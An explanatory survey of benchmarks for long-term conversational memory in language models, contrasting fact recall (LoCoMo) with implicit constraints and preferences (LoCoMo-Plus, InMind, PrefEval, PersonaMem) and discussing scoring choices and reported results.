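# Benchmarks for long-term conversational memory in language models: recalling facts and respecting implicit constraints

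## What it means for a dialogue model to remember

Long-term conversational memory is a dialogue system's ability to retain what a person told it in earlier conversations and use it when it is relevant. These systems run on large language models, which produce a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. Each item consists of past conversation, a later message, and a rule for scoring the reply.

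*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) introduces a kind of memory that most earlier tests left out. In its example, a user tells an assistant that they are preparing for an important exam and want as few distractions as possible. Many unrelated turns later, they ask whether to start watching a new TV series that everyone is talking about. The question does not mention the exam, and "yes, it's great" and "wait for the second season" would both be sensible replies if the user had said nothing else. Only a system that remembers the exam will recognize the series as the kind of distraction the user wanted to avoid. By contrast, "What was I preparing for?" refers directly to the earlier statement and has one answer, so a wrong reply is easy to identify.

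"What was I preparing for?" is a test of fact recall, which means answering a question that asks for something stated earlier and has a reference answer. The TV question is a test of an implicit constraint: a goal, state, value, preference or circumstance from the earlier conversation that limits which replies are appropriate, though the later message does not mention it. (Li and colleagues' own terms are "factual memory" and "cognitive memory".)

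### Putting the past back in front of the model

A person who heard about the exam would remember something of it in the next conversation, but a language model does not. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that these stay fixed once training ends. The paper distinguishes this parametric memory from contextual memory, which is the text the model is currently reading, and from external memory, which a product keeps in files or databases outside the model. People who believe that a chatbot remembers everything about them, or nothing, confuse the three. The exam conversation does not change the model's weights, though a company may later train a new model on its logs. The product may still have saved the conversation, but the saved words can affect a reply only if software puts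 them back into the text that the model reads. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest approach is full context, where the model reads all the earlier conversation available to the system before every reply. *Agent Memory* (2026), a study of what memory systems cost to run, treats this as the natural baseline but notes that models routinely lose facts in the middle of a long text and can often reason well over only a fraction of the advertised length. Full context is also expensive. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with search on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions that each come with their own long chat history. Given up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of history, Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, used about 95,700 tokens per question and got 22.2% right. When given ten turns selected by a search, it used 1,800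 tokens and got 78.0% right. A stronger model might do far better with the long history, so the 22.2% doesn't show how well full context works in general.

Retrieval is that kind of search. Software converts each stored piece of the history into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same to the new message and passes the closest few pieces to the model. Older methods count shared words instead. Retrieval takes little computation and works for histories of any length, but *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness. The search has to choose pieces before the language model, the only component with general knowledge of the world, reads anything, and text about an exam is unlikely to score as similar to text about a TV series.

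The third way, an always-visible profile, needs no search. It is a short, maintained summary of the user that the model reads before every reply, so if the profile mentions the exam, the model sees that line when it answers the TV question. Li and colleagues tested a simple version on InMind, their benchmark of 125 items in which the important fact does not resemble the later message. A small model, GPT-5-mini, rewrote a text file of at most 200 lines after each session. Replies took the fact into account 68.8% of the time with this file, compared with at most 16.0% for any retrieval set-up and 84.0% when the researchers put the fact right next to the message. They offer the file as a diagnostic and do not recommend it as a design, because the 200 lines fill up and some facts displace others, and because the model processes the user's whole profile at every turn, which raises privacy concerns.

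Commercial assistants mix these methods. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes retrieval from past chats alongside a set of topics that Claude saves as it goes. An older version wrote a daily summary and supplied it to every new standalone chat. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that maintains an up-to-date synthesis of a user's past ChatGPT conversations.

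### Writing, storing, selecting, using

Researchers divide memory into slightly different steps. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading, while Zhou and colleagues use construction, retrieval and answering. Four steps are enough to trace the information about the exam from the first conversation to the reply, and it can be lost at any of them.

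Writing turns conversation into a stored record. A summariser might reduce the exam session to "user is a student" and omit the part about distractions, which no later step could recover. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit instruction to remember something. An exam mentioned in passing would not have provided such a cue. Some omissions are deliberate: by default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, so a benchmark item about an allergy could score a privacy setting as a memory failure.

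Storing a fact means keeping an accurate record of it. A later session may overwrite the record of the exam, or the system may drop it when the profile is full. The record can also go out of date, as when a system still advises against the TV series after the exam is over. OpenAI gives the example of a trip to Singapore in July, which ChatGPT's newer memory is supposed to put in the past tense when the trip ends.

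Selecting determines what the model reads for the current reply. A search on the TV question will tend to retrieve earlier talk about television and miss the exam. To distinguish failures of selecting from failures of writing, Zhou and colleagues bypassed the search in six memory systems (software that writes, organises and retrieves records of past conversations) and gave the answering model the records that came from the relevant turns. With four of the six, the model still did substantially worse than when it was given those turns from the raw conversation, which points to information lost in writing. The other two, MemoryBank and A-Mem, came close to the raw conversation, but their accuracy was 21 to 22 percentage points lower when an ordinary search had to find the records. Search is harder in InMind because the later messages do not resemble the relevant fact. The text that the model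 read included that fact in between 0.8% and 12.0% of cases, depending on the memory system.

Using a remembered fact depends on the model itself. It can have the line about the exam in its context and still reply with a cheerful yes. On InMind, GPT-5-mini failed 16% of the time to apply a fact placed right beside the message. Failures are much more common when the model has to work from a long history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Li and colleagues ran on LoCoMo-Plus, had the entire conversation available but scored 26.06% on the implicit constraints, compared with 71.78% on the direct questions of the original LoCoMo. That run used no record-keeping software, so errors in writing or storing cannot explain the low score. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the model overlooked the earlier remark among hundreds of others or noticed it and failed to act on it.

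### Repeating a fact, applying it, leaving it alone

A system can recall a fact reliably and still fail to act on it. With one choice of embedding, A-Mem answered 100.0% of InMind's direct questions but applied the same facts to only 9.6% of the indirect ones. xMemory correctly named a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, then recommended macarons, which contain almond flour. Li and colleagues warn that this can mislead users, because people check an assistant's memory by asking what it remembers, which is the one thing retrieval does well.

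OpenAI also tests the two abilities separately. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's 2026 results as 82.8% for factual recall and 71.3% for adherence to preferences, up from 67.9% and 55.3% a year before. The gap of about eleven points is much smaller than InMind's, probably partly because the test items are different. OpenAI's example is a vegetarian who asks for meal-prep ideas. Similarly, in OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food asks what to have for lunch. In both examples, the preference and the request are about food, so a search can match them by topic. The exam and the TV series offer much less overlap.

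A dialogue model also has to recognise when a message calls for nothing from the past. If the user asks how to patch a bicycle tyre, the reply should not open with revision tips prompted by an earlier conversation. Irrelevant memories can also do harm in less visible ways. In *Memory Makes the Difference*, Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the stored pieces that contained the answer to a question, then added irrelevant pieces and graded the replies again. One grade measured whether the reply respected constraints from earlier conversation. Where that grade changed, it improved in only 38% of cases on one dataset and 36% on the other, so the irrelevant pieces lowered it more often than they raised it. These percentages leave out every reply whose grade stayed the same, and some of the study's comparisons rest on few replies.

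An assistant that mentioned the exam in every reply would be very annoying to use, but it would still pass InMind's TV item. InMind's items reward applying a fact and do not penalise bringing one up needlessly, so a system could learn to over-warn without losing marks, as Li and colleagues concede.

### The parts of a benchmark item

Any of these abilities can become a test item, and the items have the same four parts. The history is usually a series of dated sessions, each made of turns. Somewhere in it is the cue, the turn or turns carrying the information that should matter later. The probe is the later message to which the system must reply (LoCoMo-Plus calls it a "trigger"), and the scoring rule separates good replies from bad ones. In Li and colleagues' notation the history is *H* = {*u*₁, *a*₁, …, *u*ₜ, *a*ₜ}, with *u* for the user's messages and *a* for the assistant's replies; the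 probe is *q*ₜ₊₁ and the reply under test is *a*ₜ₊₁. The exam can serve for all three abilities with the same history and the same cue:

| | Repeating the fact | Applying it unasked | Leaving it unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History** | Weeks of chat on many subjects | The same | The same |
| **Cue** | The user is preparing for an exam and wants few distractions | The same | The same |
| **Probe** | "What was I preparing for?" | "Should I start that new series?" | "How do I patch a bicycle tyre?" |
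| **Scoring rule** | The reply must match the reference answer, "an exam" | Any reply passes that takes the exam into account | The reply fails if it brings up the exam |

A probe can be a remark instead of a question. In one LoCoMo-Plus item, a speaker gives up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis, and months later remarks that they barely recognise the person who used to grab whatever sounded good. A program could check a reply to "Why did you stop drinking sugary drinks?" by looking for the expected answer, but the remark has no expected answer, so the reply has to be judged on whether it shows awareness of the earlier change. Newer benchmarks usually use an LLM judge for this, a language model that grades the tested system's replies.

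Reusing a cue, as in the table, also makes a failure easier to interpret. Every InMind item has a direct and an indirect probe for the same fact. A system that passes the direct probe but fails the indirect one had evidently stored the fact.

### From Multi-Session Chat to implicit constraints

Items of this form are fairly recent. Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021), in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, released Multi-Session Chat, in which paid crowdworkers played assigned characters over as many as five short sessions. The workers pretended that hours or days had passed between sessions, and read summaries of what the characters had already told each other. A five-session conversation ran to about 66 utterances, at a time when leading chat models such as BlenderBot read at most 128 tokens. The dataset had no probes with reference answers. Xu and colleagues instead used human ratings and perplexity, a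 measure of how badly a model predicts what the human speaker said next (lower is better), and found that models which retrieved or summarised past sessions beat the standard ones. Perplexity is a crude measure of memory, though. In the fifth session, access to the earlier dialogue lowered it only from 9.30 to 9.08 overall, but from 10.46 to 7.94 on the opening lines, where people return to earlier topics. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, observed that existing work still stopped at five sessions, and built LoCoMo, with much longer conversations and direct questions about what the speakers had said. In 2026, LoCoMo-Plus inserted new cues and probes into LoCoMo's conversations to test implicit constraints, and InMind planted its facts in a 47-session history from LongMemEval.

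## How LoCoMo tests recall of stated facts

Developers report LoCoMo more often than any other test of conversational memory, and most use only its direct questions about what two speakers have told each other. Maharana and colleagues had language models write the conversations and asked people to correct them, because collecting months of private chat from real people would have been slow and legally awkward.

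### Building the conversations

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo generated both sides of each conversation. Maharana and colleagues started each speaker from a four- or five-sentence description from the Multi-Session Chat dataset. The model expanded this into a persona with details such as a name, age, daily habits, relationships and goals.

They then used another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write each speaker a timeline of up to 25 dated events covering six to twelve months. The model began with three unconnected events and added more in batches of three, with each new event following from one already on the list. In one example, Jack wants to become a hotel manager, enrols on a hotel management course in July and posts about it enthusiastically three months later. The resulting temporal event graph gives each event a date and a link to whatever caused it.

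So that the speakers have news to exchange, the model receives the timeline events that have happened to its speaker since the last session. It also receives the persona, a running summary of earlier sessions and a few relevant "observations", which are one-sentence facts extracted from earlier turns, such as "Melanie is going swimming with the kids." The speakers therefore rely on a summary and retrieved facts to recall earlier sessions, and they sometimes contradict what they said months before.

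The speakers also share pictures. The sender's model writes a caption for a photo, turns the caption into search keywords and takes a matching image from the web. The other speaker's model reads an automatically generated caption of that image and responds to it.

Human annotators then corrected the conversations, editing nearly 15% of the turns and removing or replacing about 19% of the images. Some edits fixed contradictions, and others made the dialogue match the timeline. For example, the event graph had Joseph attending a photography workshop, but the model had written about a photoshoot, so the annotator changed the line. Most of the text is still machine-written, and Maharana and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully reflect real online conversation.

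The last step was to add questions. Each has a reference answer, worded as closely as possible to the conversation, and a list of the turns that contain the evidence. With that list, a researcher can measure target recall, the share of questions for which the text given to the answering model contained the evidence. The researcher can then attribute a wrong answer to a failure of either search or reading.

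### Fifty conversations or ten

Papers report different sizes for LoCoMo because it has two versions. Maharana and colleagues first described it in February 2024 as 50 conversations that average 305 turns, 19 sessions and 9,209 tokens, with 7,512 questions. Their second version, published at the ACL conference that August, has ten conversations that average 588 turns, 27 sessions and 16,618 tokens, with 1,986 questions.

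The GitHub thread *Evaluation Benchmark Details* explains the change. The user praeclarumjj3 (2024) asked for the questions and answers, which were missing from the data then online. Adyasha Maharana replied that the team had kept the longest of the 50 conversations and was releasing those with their annotations.

Some sources still use LoCoMo's old numbers. The project's web page, by Maharana and colleagues, still gives 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, as does *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026), an article by Mem0, a company that makes memory software. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes 50 "human-human" conversations, although models wrote them. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) reports 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, but the first version had about 150 each, and only the ten-conversation release has about 200.

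The easiest way to tell which version of the data a paper used is by the number of questions. A paper that reports 1,540 or 1,986 questions used the release. The version matters most for the full-context baseline, because the released conversations are nearly twice as long as the old description suggests. Token counts also depend on the model and on how researchers format the text. *Mnemon* (2026), which compares 15 memory systems, reports 21,613 tokens for the full history with gpt-4.1-mini.

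### Five types of question

Maharana and colleagues sort the questions into five types by what is needed to answer them. A single-hop question needs evidence from one session, and a multi-hop question needs evidence from several. A temporal question requires the system to work out when something happened. An open-domain question combines what a speaker said with general knowledge. An adversarial question has no answer in the conversation, and the system should recognise that. The questions below illustrate each type using details from LoCoMo's conversation between Caroline and Melanie.

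| Type | Number in LoCoMo | Illustrative question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | What cause was Melanie's charity race for? | Mental health |
| Multi-hop | 282 | What kinds of exercise does Melanie do? | Swimming (from one session) and running (from another) |
| Temporal | 321 | When did Caroline go to the support group? | 7 May 2023 |
| Open-domain | 96 | Would Caroline rather study psychology or accounting? | Psychology, since counselling interests her |
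| Adversarial | 446 | What did Caroline learn from running her charity race? | No answer: Melanie ran the race |

In a session dated 8 May, Caroline says she went to the group "yesterday". She never mentions 7 May in the dialogue, so a system that stores her sentence without the session date cannot work out the answer.

LoCoMo's open-domain questions come closest to testing implicit constraints, because the system has to infer something nobody stated. But the question still names Caroline and the subject, and it asks for the inference outright. Open-domain questions also make up only 6% of the 1,540 questions that most papers use.

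The data file labels the question types only by number, and papers have disagreed about what the numbers mean. *The Sleeping Agent* (Kyrkewood, 2026) takes the meanings from LoCoMo's evaluation code, where category 1 is multi-hop and category 4 is single-hop. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) goes by how the questions look, and describes category 1 as recall of single facts and category 4 as "narrative comprehension". The question counts, 282 in category 1 and 841 in category 4, show that the first reading is correct. The mistake is understandable because a question like "What kinds of exercise does Melanie do?" looks like a request for one fact, but the answer is spread over two sessions.

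### Why most papers drop the adversarial questions

Most papers report a score on the 1,540 answerable questions and leave out the 446 adversarial ones. The best reason for leaving them out is that a system can gain marks on them by discarding the conversation history. As Kyrkewood points out, LoCoMo's code gives a mark when the reply says that no information is available, and a system without the history will often say so.

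In the 2024 results, Llama-3-70B, which could read only the last 4,000 tokens of each conversation, scored 80.0 on the adversarial questions but between 12.0 and 17.0 on every other type. When Maharana and colleagues increased gpt-3.5-turbo's context from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, its single-hop score rose from 23.8 to 52.6 while its adversarial score fell from 34.8 to 14.8. If we weight the published scores by the number of questions, dropping the adversarial set cuts Llama-3-70B's overall score from 30.1 to 15.7 and raises GPT-4-turbo's from 51.6 to 62.0.

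Another common reason for excluding the adversarial questions is that they lack reference answers. Zheng, McKee and colleagues exclude them for this reason in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), and Tanguturi found that 444 of the 446 have an empty answer field. A scoring script in Mem0's code marks any reply to these questions as wrong, whether the system declined to answer or made something up. Tanguturi, whose company has a competing benchmark, concludes that the questions cannot be scored. That is true of Mem0's script, but the original rule only checks for a refusal, so it needs no reference answer. EvalScope's *LoCoMo*, a recent implementation of the test, still uses that rule.

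*Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* says these questions mainly test whether a system can spot an unanswerable question, which most systems it compares do not support. Leaving them out has also become a convention. *RecMem* (2026) excludes them because earlier papers did, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) because they are not part of the standard comparison. Tanguturi quotes a co-founder of Mem0 as saying that the benchmark "explicitly requires" leaving them out, but Maharana and colleagues included all five question types in their own overall scores for models.

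Leaving out the adversarial questions removes the part of LoCoMo that penalises a system for attributing an event to the wrong speaker, such as confidently describing a race that Caroline never ran. This error was frequent in 2024. Reporting a separate score for the adversarial questions, beside the score on answerable ones, would keep that information without rewarding a system that remembers nothing.

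### The two tasks that later work ignores

Question answering was one of three tasks in the original benchmark. Another asked models to summarise what happened to the speakers over a given period. Software then breaks each summary into small factual claims and compares them with the event graph. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, with 48.9 out of 100 for factual overlap. The errors included treating a joke by a speaker called Nate as a plan to write a screenplay, and attributing one speaker's invitation to try homemade ice cream to the other.

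In the image-dialogue task, a model continues the conversation with text and pictures. Maharana and colleagues illustrate its purpose with a recently injured speaker, who should talk about recovery rather than new adventures. This expectation is very close to an implicit constraint. But the score measures how closely the model's continuation resembles the one in the dataset, so a sensible reply on another subject also loses marks. Access to relevant observations raised the main relevance score only from 54.2 to 55.8.

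Later papers mostly mention these tasks without using them. *AMA* (2026) describes both but evaluates its system on the 1,540 questions, and *MemMark* (2026) uses only the question-answering part. Even in question answering, the model usually receives captions instead of the pictures. Kyrkewood removed 51 of the 1,986 questions because they seemed to depend on images or video.

### Scores in 2024 and in late 2026

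Maharana and colleagues scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If the reference is "7 May 2023" and the system replies "Caroline went on 7 May 2023", then *P* is 3/6, *R* is 3/3 and F1 is only 0.67, even though the answer is correct.

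Most recent papers use an LLM judge, which marks each answer right or wrong and accepts paraphrases. Judge scores are much higher than F1 scores. Zheng and colleagues got 21.37 with F1 and 46.69 with a judge for the same set of full-context answers. The table below therefore overstates the progress since 2024. Its last two columns come from *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

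| | People, 2024 (F1) | GPT-4-turbo with full context, 2024 (F1) | GPT-6 Luna with full context, 2026 (judge) | Best memory set-up in Fu and colleagues, 2026 (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 95.1 | 72.3 | 94.17 | 95.01 |
| Multi-hop | 85.8 | 51.5 | 80.85 | 93.97 |
| Temporal | 92.6 | 51.4 | 72.59 | 93.77 |
| Open-domain | 75.4 | 38.5 | 45.83 | 73.96 |
| Adversarial | 89.4 | 15.7 | left out | left out |
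| Overall | 87.9 | 51.6 | 84.22 | 93.25 |

GPT-4-turbo was the best model in 2024, but it trailed people by 36 points overall and 41 on temporal questions. The human scores call for some caution. They are identical in both versions of the paper even though the set of conversations changed, so they probably describe the original 50 conversations.

By late 2026, a model could do well on LoCoMo by reading the whole history. Fu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna this way, without any extra reasoning, and it answered 84.22% of the 1,540 questions correctly. It scored 88.96% with their memory system, SoMem, which lets a model organise its notes in linked documents and look things up in them. The 93.25% in the table is the score when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the notes and Qwen 3.8 Flash read them.

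Smaller models still score noticeably lower. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 78.25% overall with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that runs on local hardware, but only 56.38% on multi-hop questions and 46.88% on open-domain ones. Open-domain questions are also the weakest type for GPT-6 Luna, making up 6% of the questions but about a fifth of its errors.

Companies that sell memory software publish higher figures. Mem0 reports a score of 92.5% and lists its competitors' self-reported scores as 88.2% for Dakera, 94.7% for Zep, 96.1% for ZeroMemory, and either 92.2% or 96.1% for ByteRover, which has published both. These companies used different answering models, judges and search settings. When ByteRover tested its rivals, Zep scored 75.1% and Mem0 scored 66.9%, although the Mem0 figure seems to come from an older version. Fu and colleagues ran Mem0 with GPT-6 Luna and got 80.32%. Lenient judges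 and errors in LoCoMo's answer key make small differences between the top scores even harder to interpret.

### What a high score establishes

A system with a high LoCoMo score can find a stated fact in a conversation of about 17,000 tokens and report it when asked. The score does not show that the memory software helped, because a strong model can do without it on histories this short. GPT-6 Luna with the full history beat five of the seven memory systems that Fu and colleagues ran with the same model, including Mem0 and A-Mem. A memory system that scores in the eighties may still save a lot of money, since Mem0 says that its software passes about 7,000 tokens per question to the model, compared with more than 25,000 for full context.

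Direct questions also make the search easy. "When did Caroline go to the support group?" contains the speaker's name and the words "support group", and the evidence contains roughly the same words. In the 2024 experiments, the search passed the model five turns from conversations that averaged nearly 600. Those five included the evidence for 68.0% of single-hop questions and 70.4% of temporal ones. The figure was 35.4% for multi-hop questions, because their evidence is spread over several sessions, and 33.1% for open-domain questions, whose wording is often further from the evidence. On InMind, whose probes do not resemble the relevant fact, the best memory system reached only 12.0%.

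This is why simple search often does as well as complex memory systems on LoCoMo. *Leto* (2026) presents a new memory system, but plain retrieval beat it on single-hop questions by 82.05% to 76.69%. Zheng and colleagues gave a small model tools to search the original messages by keyword and by similarity. Before any training, it answered 48.55% of the questions correctly, while the best system that stored condensed memories answered 37.66%. A developer who tunes a system on LoCoMo will therefore tend to keep the original wording and improve the search, which does little for a user who asks about a TV series during exam season.

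An experiment with SoMem gives the clearest evidence of what LoCoMo leaves out. One of SoMem's files, Core, is an always-visible profile of the user's long-term preferences and standing requirements, much like the profile that worked best on InMind. When Fu and colleagues removed Core, the overall LoCoMo score stayed at 88.96%, which they explain by noting that LoCoMo has no question type for preferences or standing instructions. Removing access to the original messages lowered the score to 80.32%.

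### The case for testing recall anyway

Fact recall is easier to score than subtler tests because people can agree on the answer. For example, anyone can check that Caroline went to the support group on 7 May by looking up the turn in the conversation. When Kyrkewood compared an LLM judge with a person on 60 of these questions, the two agreed on 57. Researchers can also score answers with F1, without a judge. Agreement would be much harder to reach on whether a reply about a TV series showed enough awareness of an exam.

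The test also takes little compute, so it is practical to repeat it after every change to the software. A memory system has to process only ten conversations, each of which is used for about 200 questions. LongMemEval-S has a separate history for every question, so the same system would have to process 500 histories.

Direct questions can also show exactly what information a system has lost. Kyrkewood used a model to condense older sessions into short summaries. Only 15.6% of the answers to temporal questions were then correct, compared with 45.9% for single-hop questions. The summaries recorded that Caroline had gone to a support group but left out the date, and they kept only about 3% of dates and other time expressions word for word. Adding one sentence to the instructions, telling the model to preserve these expressions, raised that share to 62% and the temporal score to 47.0%. The fault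 would have been harder to isolate with an indirect probe, because a poor reply could just as easily have come from a failed search or from a model that did not recognize why the date mattered.

Recall is also necessary for every other use of memory. A system cannot take an allergy into account if it has no record of it. A system that does badly on direct questions is therefore unlikely to do well on indirect ones, but a high score on direct questions is not enough to predict how it will do on indirect ones.

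Even a low score needs careful interpretation, because LoCoMo treats almost every detail as worth keeping. One of its speakers, Joanna, is allergic to most animals with fur. A system that keeps only a short profile might reasonably record the allergy and forget the date she finished her screenplay. The system would lose points for the missing date, but LoCoMo would never test whether it remembers the allergy when Joanna asks for help choosing a pet.

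## Choosing what the model should have retained

LoCoMo mainly tests whether a system can recall what the speakers said. Before writing any conversations, anyone building a benchmark has to choose what the model should have retained. An item can depend on a fact, a preference, a temporary circumstance such as a broken leg, or a habit that the model should have picked up from experience. This choice affects how many replies count as correct and how much people will argue about them.

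### One reference answer or a set of acceptable replies

In LoCoMo-Plus, Li and colleagues put the difference formally. A factual item has one reference answer, *y*∗, and a reply is correct if it matches *y*∗ in wording or meaning. An implicit constraint *c* has no reference answer. It divides the possible replies into those that respect it and those that do not, and any reply *a* in the following set is acceptable:

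*A_c* = {*a* : *a* is consistent with *c*}

For the user who wants few distractions before an exam, *A_c* includes "save it for afterwards", "one episode on Sunday would be a nice break" and many other replies, but not "Yes, start tonight".

However, *A_c* also includes "No, the reviews are terrible", which a system could say without any memory of the exam. Let *p*₀ be the probability that a system which never saw the cue gives a reply in *A_c*. If *p*₀ is high, a pass is weak evidence of memory. A benchmark can address this by using probes for which the usual reply breaks the constraint, or by requiring more than consistency, as Li and colleagues do. Their LLM judge passes a reply that explicitly acknowledges the cue or adapts to it, and fails a generic reply that ignores it.

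The judge's rule therefore doesn't quite match the definition. The reply about terrible reviews is in *A_c* but should fail. The reply "I know your exam is coming up, but start it tonight anyway" is outside *A_c* but could pass because it acknowledges the cue.

### Causes, states, goals and values

Li and colleagues divide implicit constraints into four types. The definitions below come from their instructions to the models that wrote the cues, and each example is from the benchmark.

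| Type | Definition | Cue | Probe, weeks or months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An earlier cause or condition affects a later event | The speaker gave up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis | They barely recognise the person who used to grab whatever sounded good |
| State | A physical or emotional state influences later behaviour | Their boss yelled at them over a mistake, and they feel hollow | They have redesigned the workflow and asked two coworkers to double-check it |
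| Goal | A long-term intention or plan influences current choices | They are saving up for a vintage convertible | Their happiest moments come from camping trips, not from buying things |
| Value | A belief or value shapes later reactions | They turn down clients with unrealistic deadlines to protect their team | They realise that they have ignored how exhausted their own family is |

The types overlap because "causal" describes a relation between two events, and the cause can be a person's state, goal or value. Li and colleagues say that lingering anxiety motivated the cautious behaviour in the workflow example, which makes that example causal as well. Giving up sugary drinks could equally be a goal. Their general description of this kind of memory includes preferences, but preferences have no type of their own.

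Li and colleagues call the four types "interacting components", so they may not have intended a strict classification. The writing model received the type as an instruction, so the label records what the model was supposed to write. A simple check could remove the labels, have two people sort the items, and measure how often they agree. The main results combine all the implicit constraints into one score, so they cannot show whether models do worse on values than on goals.

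A more practical distinction is how long the information stays true. *PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates states, which are short-term signals such as a current goal or constraint, from traits, which are lasting preferences, values and habits. Someone who feels hollow after an argument at work may feel fine a week later, but their commitment to protecting their team could last a whole career. If the probe comes months after the cue, a question about a state also tests whether the system can judge if that state still holds.

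In the convertible example, it is also hard to say which replies the constraint rules out, because "Camping sounds lovely" does not conflict with saving for a car. The definition of *A_c* works well when the user asks for advice that could go against the cue, but less well when they are only thinking aloud.

### Preferences, stated or implied

Preferences are the most common alternative to facts. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which pairs 1,000 preferences with later requests on 20 everyday topics. For example, a user might say they don't like jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. Zhao and colleagues wrote the requests so that a generic reply would probably go against the preference, which keeps *p*₀ low.

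Each preference appears in three forms. In the explicit form, the user states it. In one implicit form, the user accepts or rejects options the assistant offers. In the other implicit form, a conversation of four to eight turns on another subject includes a single sentence that reveals the preference. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat then separate the preference from the request.

With only ten unrelated turns between the preference and the request, most of the 2024 models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. On restaurant requests after 300 turns, this raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 14% to 98%, so the model could evidently retrieve the preference but usually didn't without the reminder. The reminder also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91% after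 ten turns. After 300 turns, however, Gemini scored 5% even with the reminder, which suggests that it could no longer retrieve the preference.

A benchmark can also test a whole user profile. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, which is built from the simulated histories of 20 people whose tastes and circumstances change over time. The model chooses one of four replies, and the wrong ones ignore the user's profile or rely on outdated information. Guessing would score 25%, and the best models of early 2025 scored 52%.

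Scores on PersonaMem varied widely across its seven types of request. The 15 models averaged 72% when they had to recall why a preference had changed, but 36% when they had to apply information about the user in a new setting. They averaged only 18% on requests for something the user had not tried before. That is worse than guessing, probably because the models tended to choose options that mentioned things from the history.

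More recent scores on both benchmarks come mostly from small models. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, compared nine methods, most using Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the accuracy of six of the nine, in per cent.

| Method | PersonaMem, 32,000 tokens | PersonaMem, 128,000 tokens | PrefEval, explicit | PrefEval, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 42.17 | 20.74 | 32.40 | 25.90 |
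| Ordinary retrieval | 52.41 | 38.02 | 47.40 | 32.40 |
| Mem0 | 48.53 | 39.67 | 57.60 | 46.40 |
| A-Mem | 55.42 | 39.88 | 62.30 | 52.80 |
| MemSkill (with an 80-billion-parameter model) | 64.45 | 55.37 | 82.60 | 68.40 |
| HiPS, their own method | 73.49 | 62.01 | 89.20 | 69.40 |

HiPS trains a model to decide what to keep in a compact user profile. Han and colleagues trained the model on questions from PersonaMem, which partly explains its scores on that benchmark, but they did not train it on PrefEval. All nine methods did better on explicit preferences than on implicit ones, and the gap was widest for HiPS, at almost 20 points.

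Implicit preferences are not always harder than explicit ones, though. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GraphRAG, which organises the history as a network of linked entities. With Gemma3-4B, GraphRAG scored 58.0% on explicit preferences and 69.7% on implicit ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored higher on explicit preferences, at 51.2% compared with 37.7% on implicit ones.

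### Hidden preferences and stereotypes

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the preferences harder to spot in *PersonaMem-v2*. They argue that people mostly use chatbots as tools and rarely describe themselves. In the benchmark's conversations, a user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to mention what they like to eat. The benchmark covers 1,000 simulated users. The OpenAI models tested, including versions of GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), about 95% of the signals about the user are implicit.

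PersonaMem-v2 also shows how a model can appear to remember a user when it is only guessing. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 48.9% on preferences that fit a stereotype of the user's background, 41.6% on neutral preferences and 33.0% on preferences that go against the stereotype. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models partly rely on assumptions about groups of people. This means *p*₀ is higher when the user's taste is predictable, so a benchmark of users with typical tastes would overstate how much a system remembers.

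The models also confused users with other people. They scored 42.1% on the user's own preferences, but 17.5% when they had to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's. For example, a user who pastes in a friend's message about loving camping has not said that they like camping themselves. Test items like this are easy to write, and they expose systems that save every preference mentioned.

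### Circumstances that override a preference

Sometimes remembering a preference leads to the wrong answer. *Toward Multi-Session Personalized Conversation* (Li, Bantupalli and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImplexConv, which has 2,500 histories of about 100 sessions each. Its "opposed" items combine a trait, such as enjoying sports, with a circumstance that interferes with it, such as a broken leg. A later question relates to the trait, but the correct answer must reflect the circumstance. Five other conversations resemble the question more closely than the one about the broken leg does, so a search tends to find those first.

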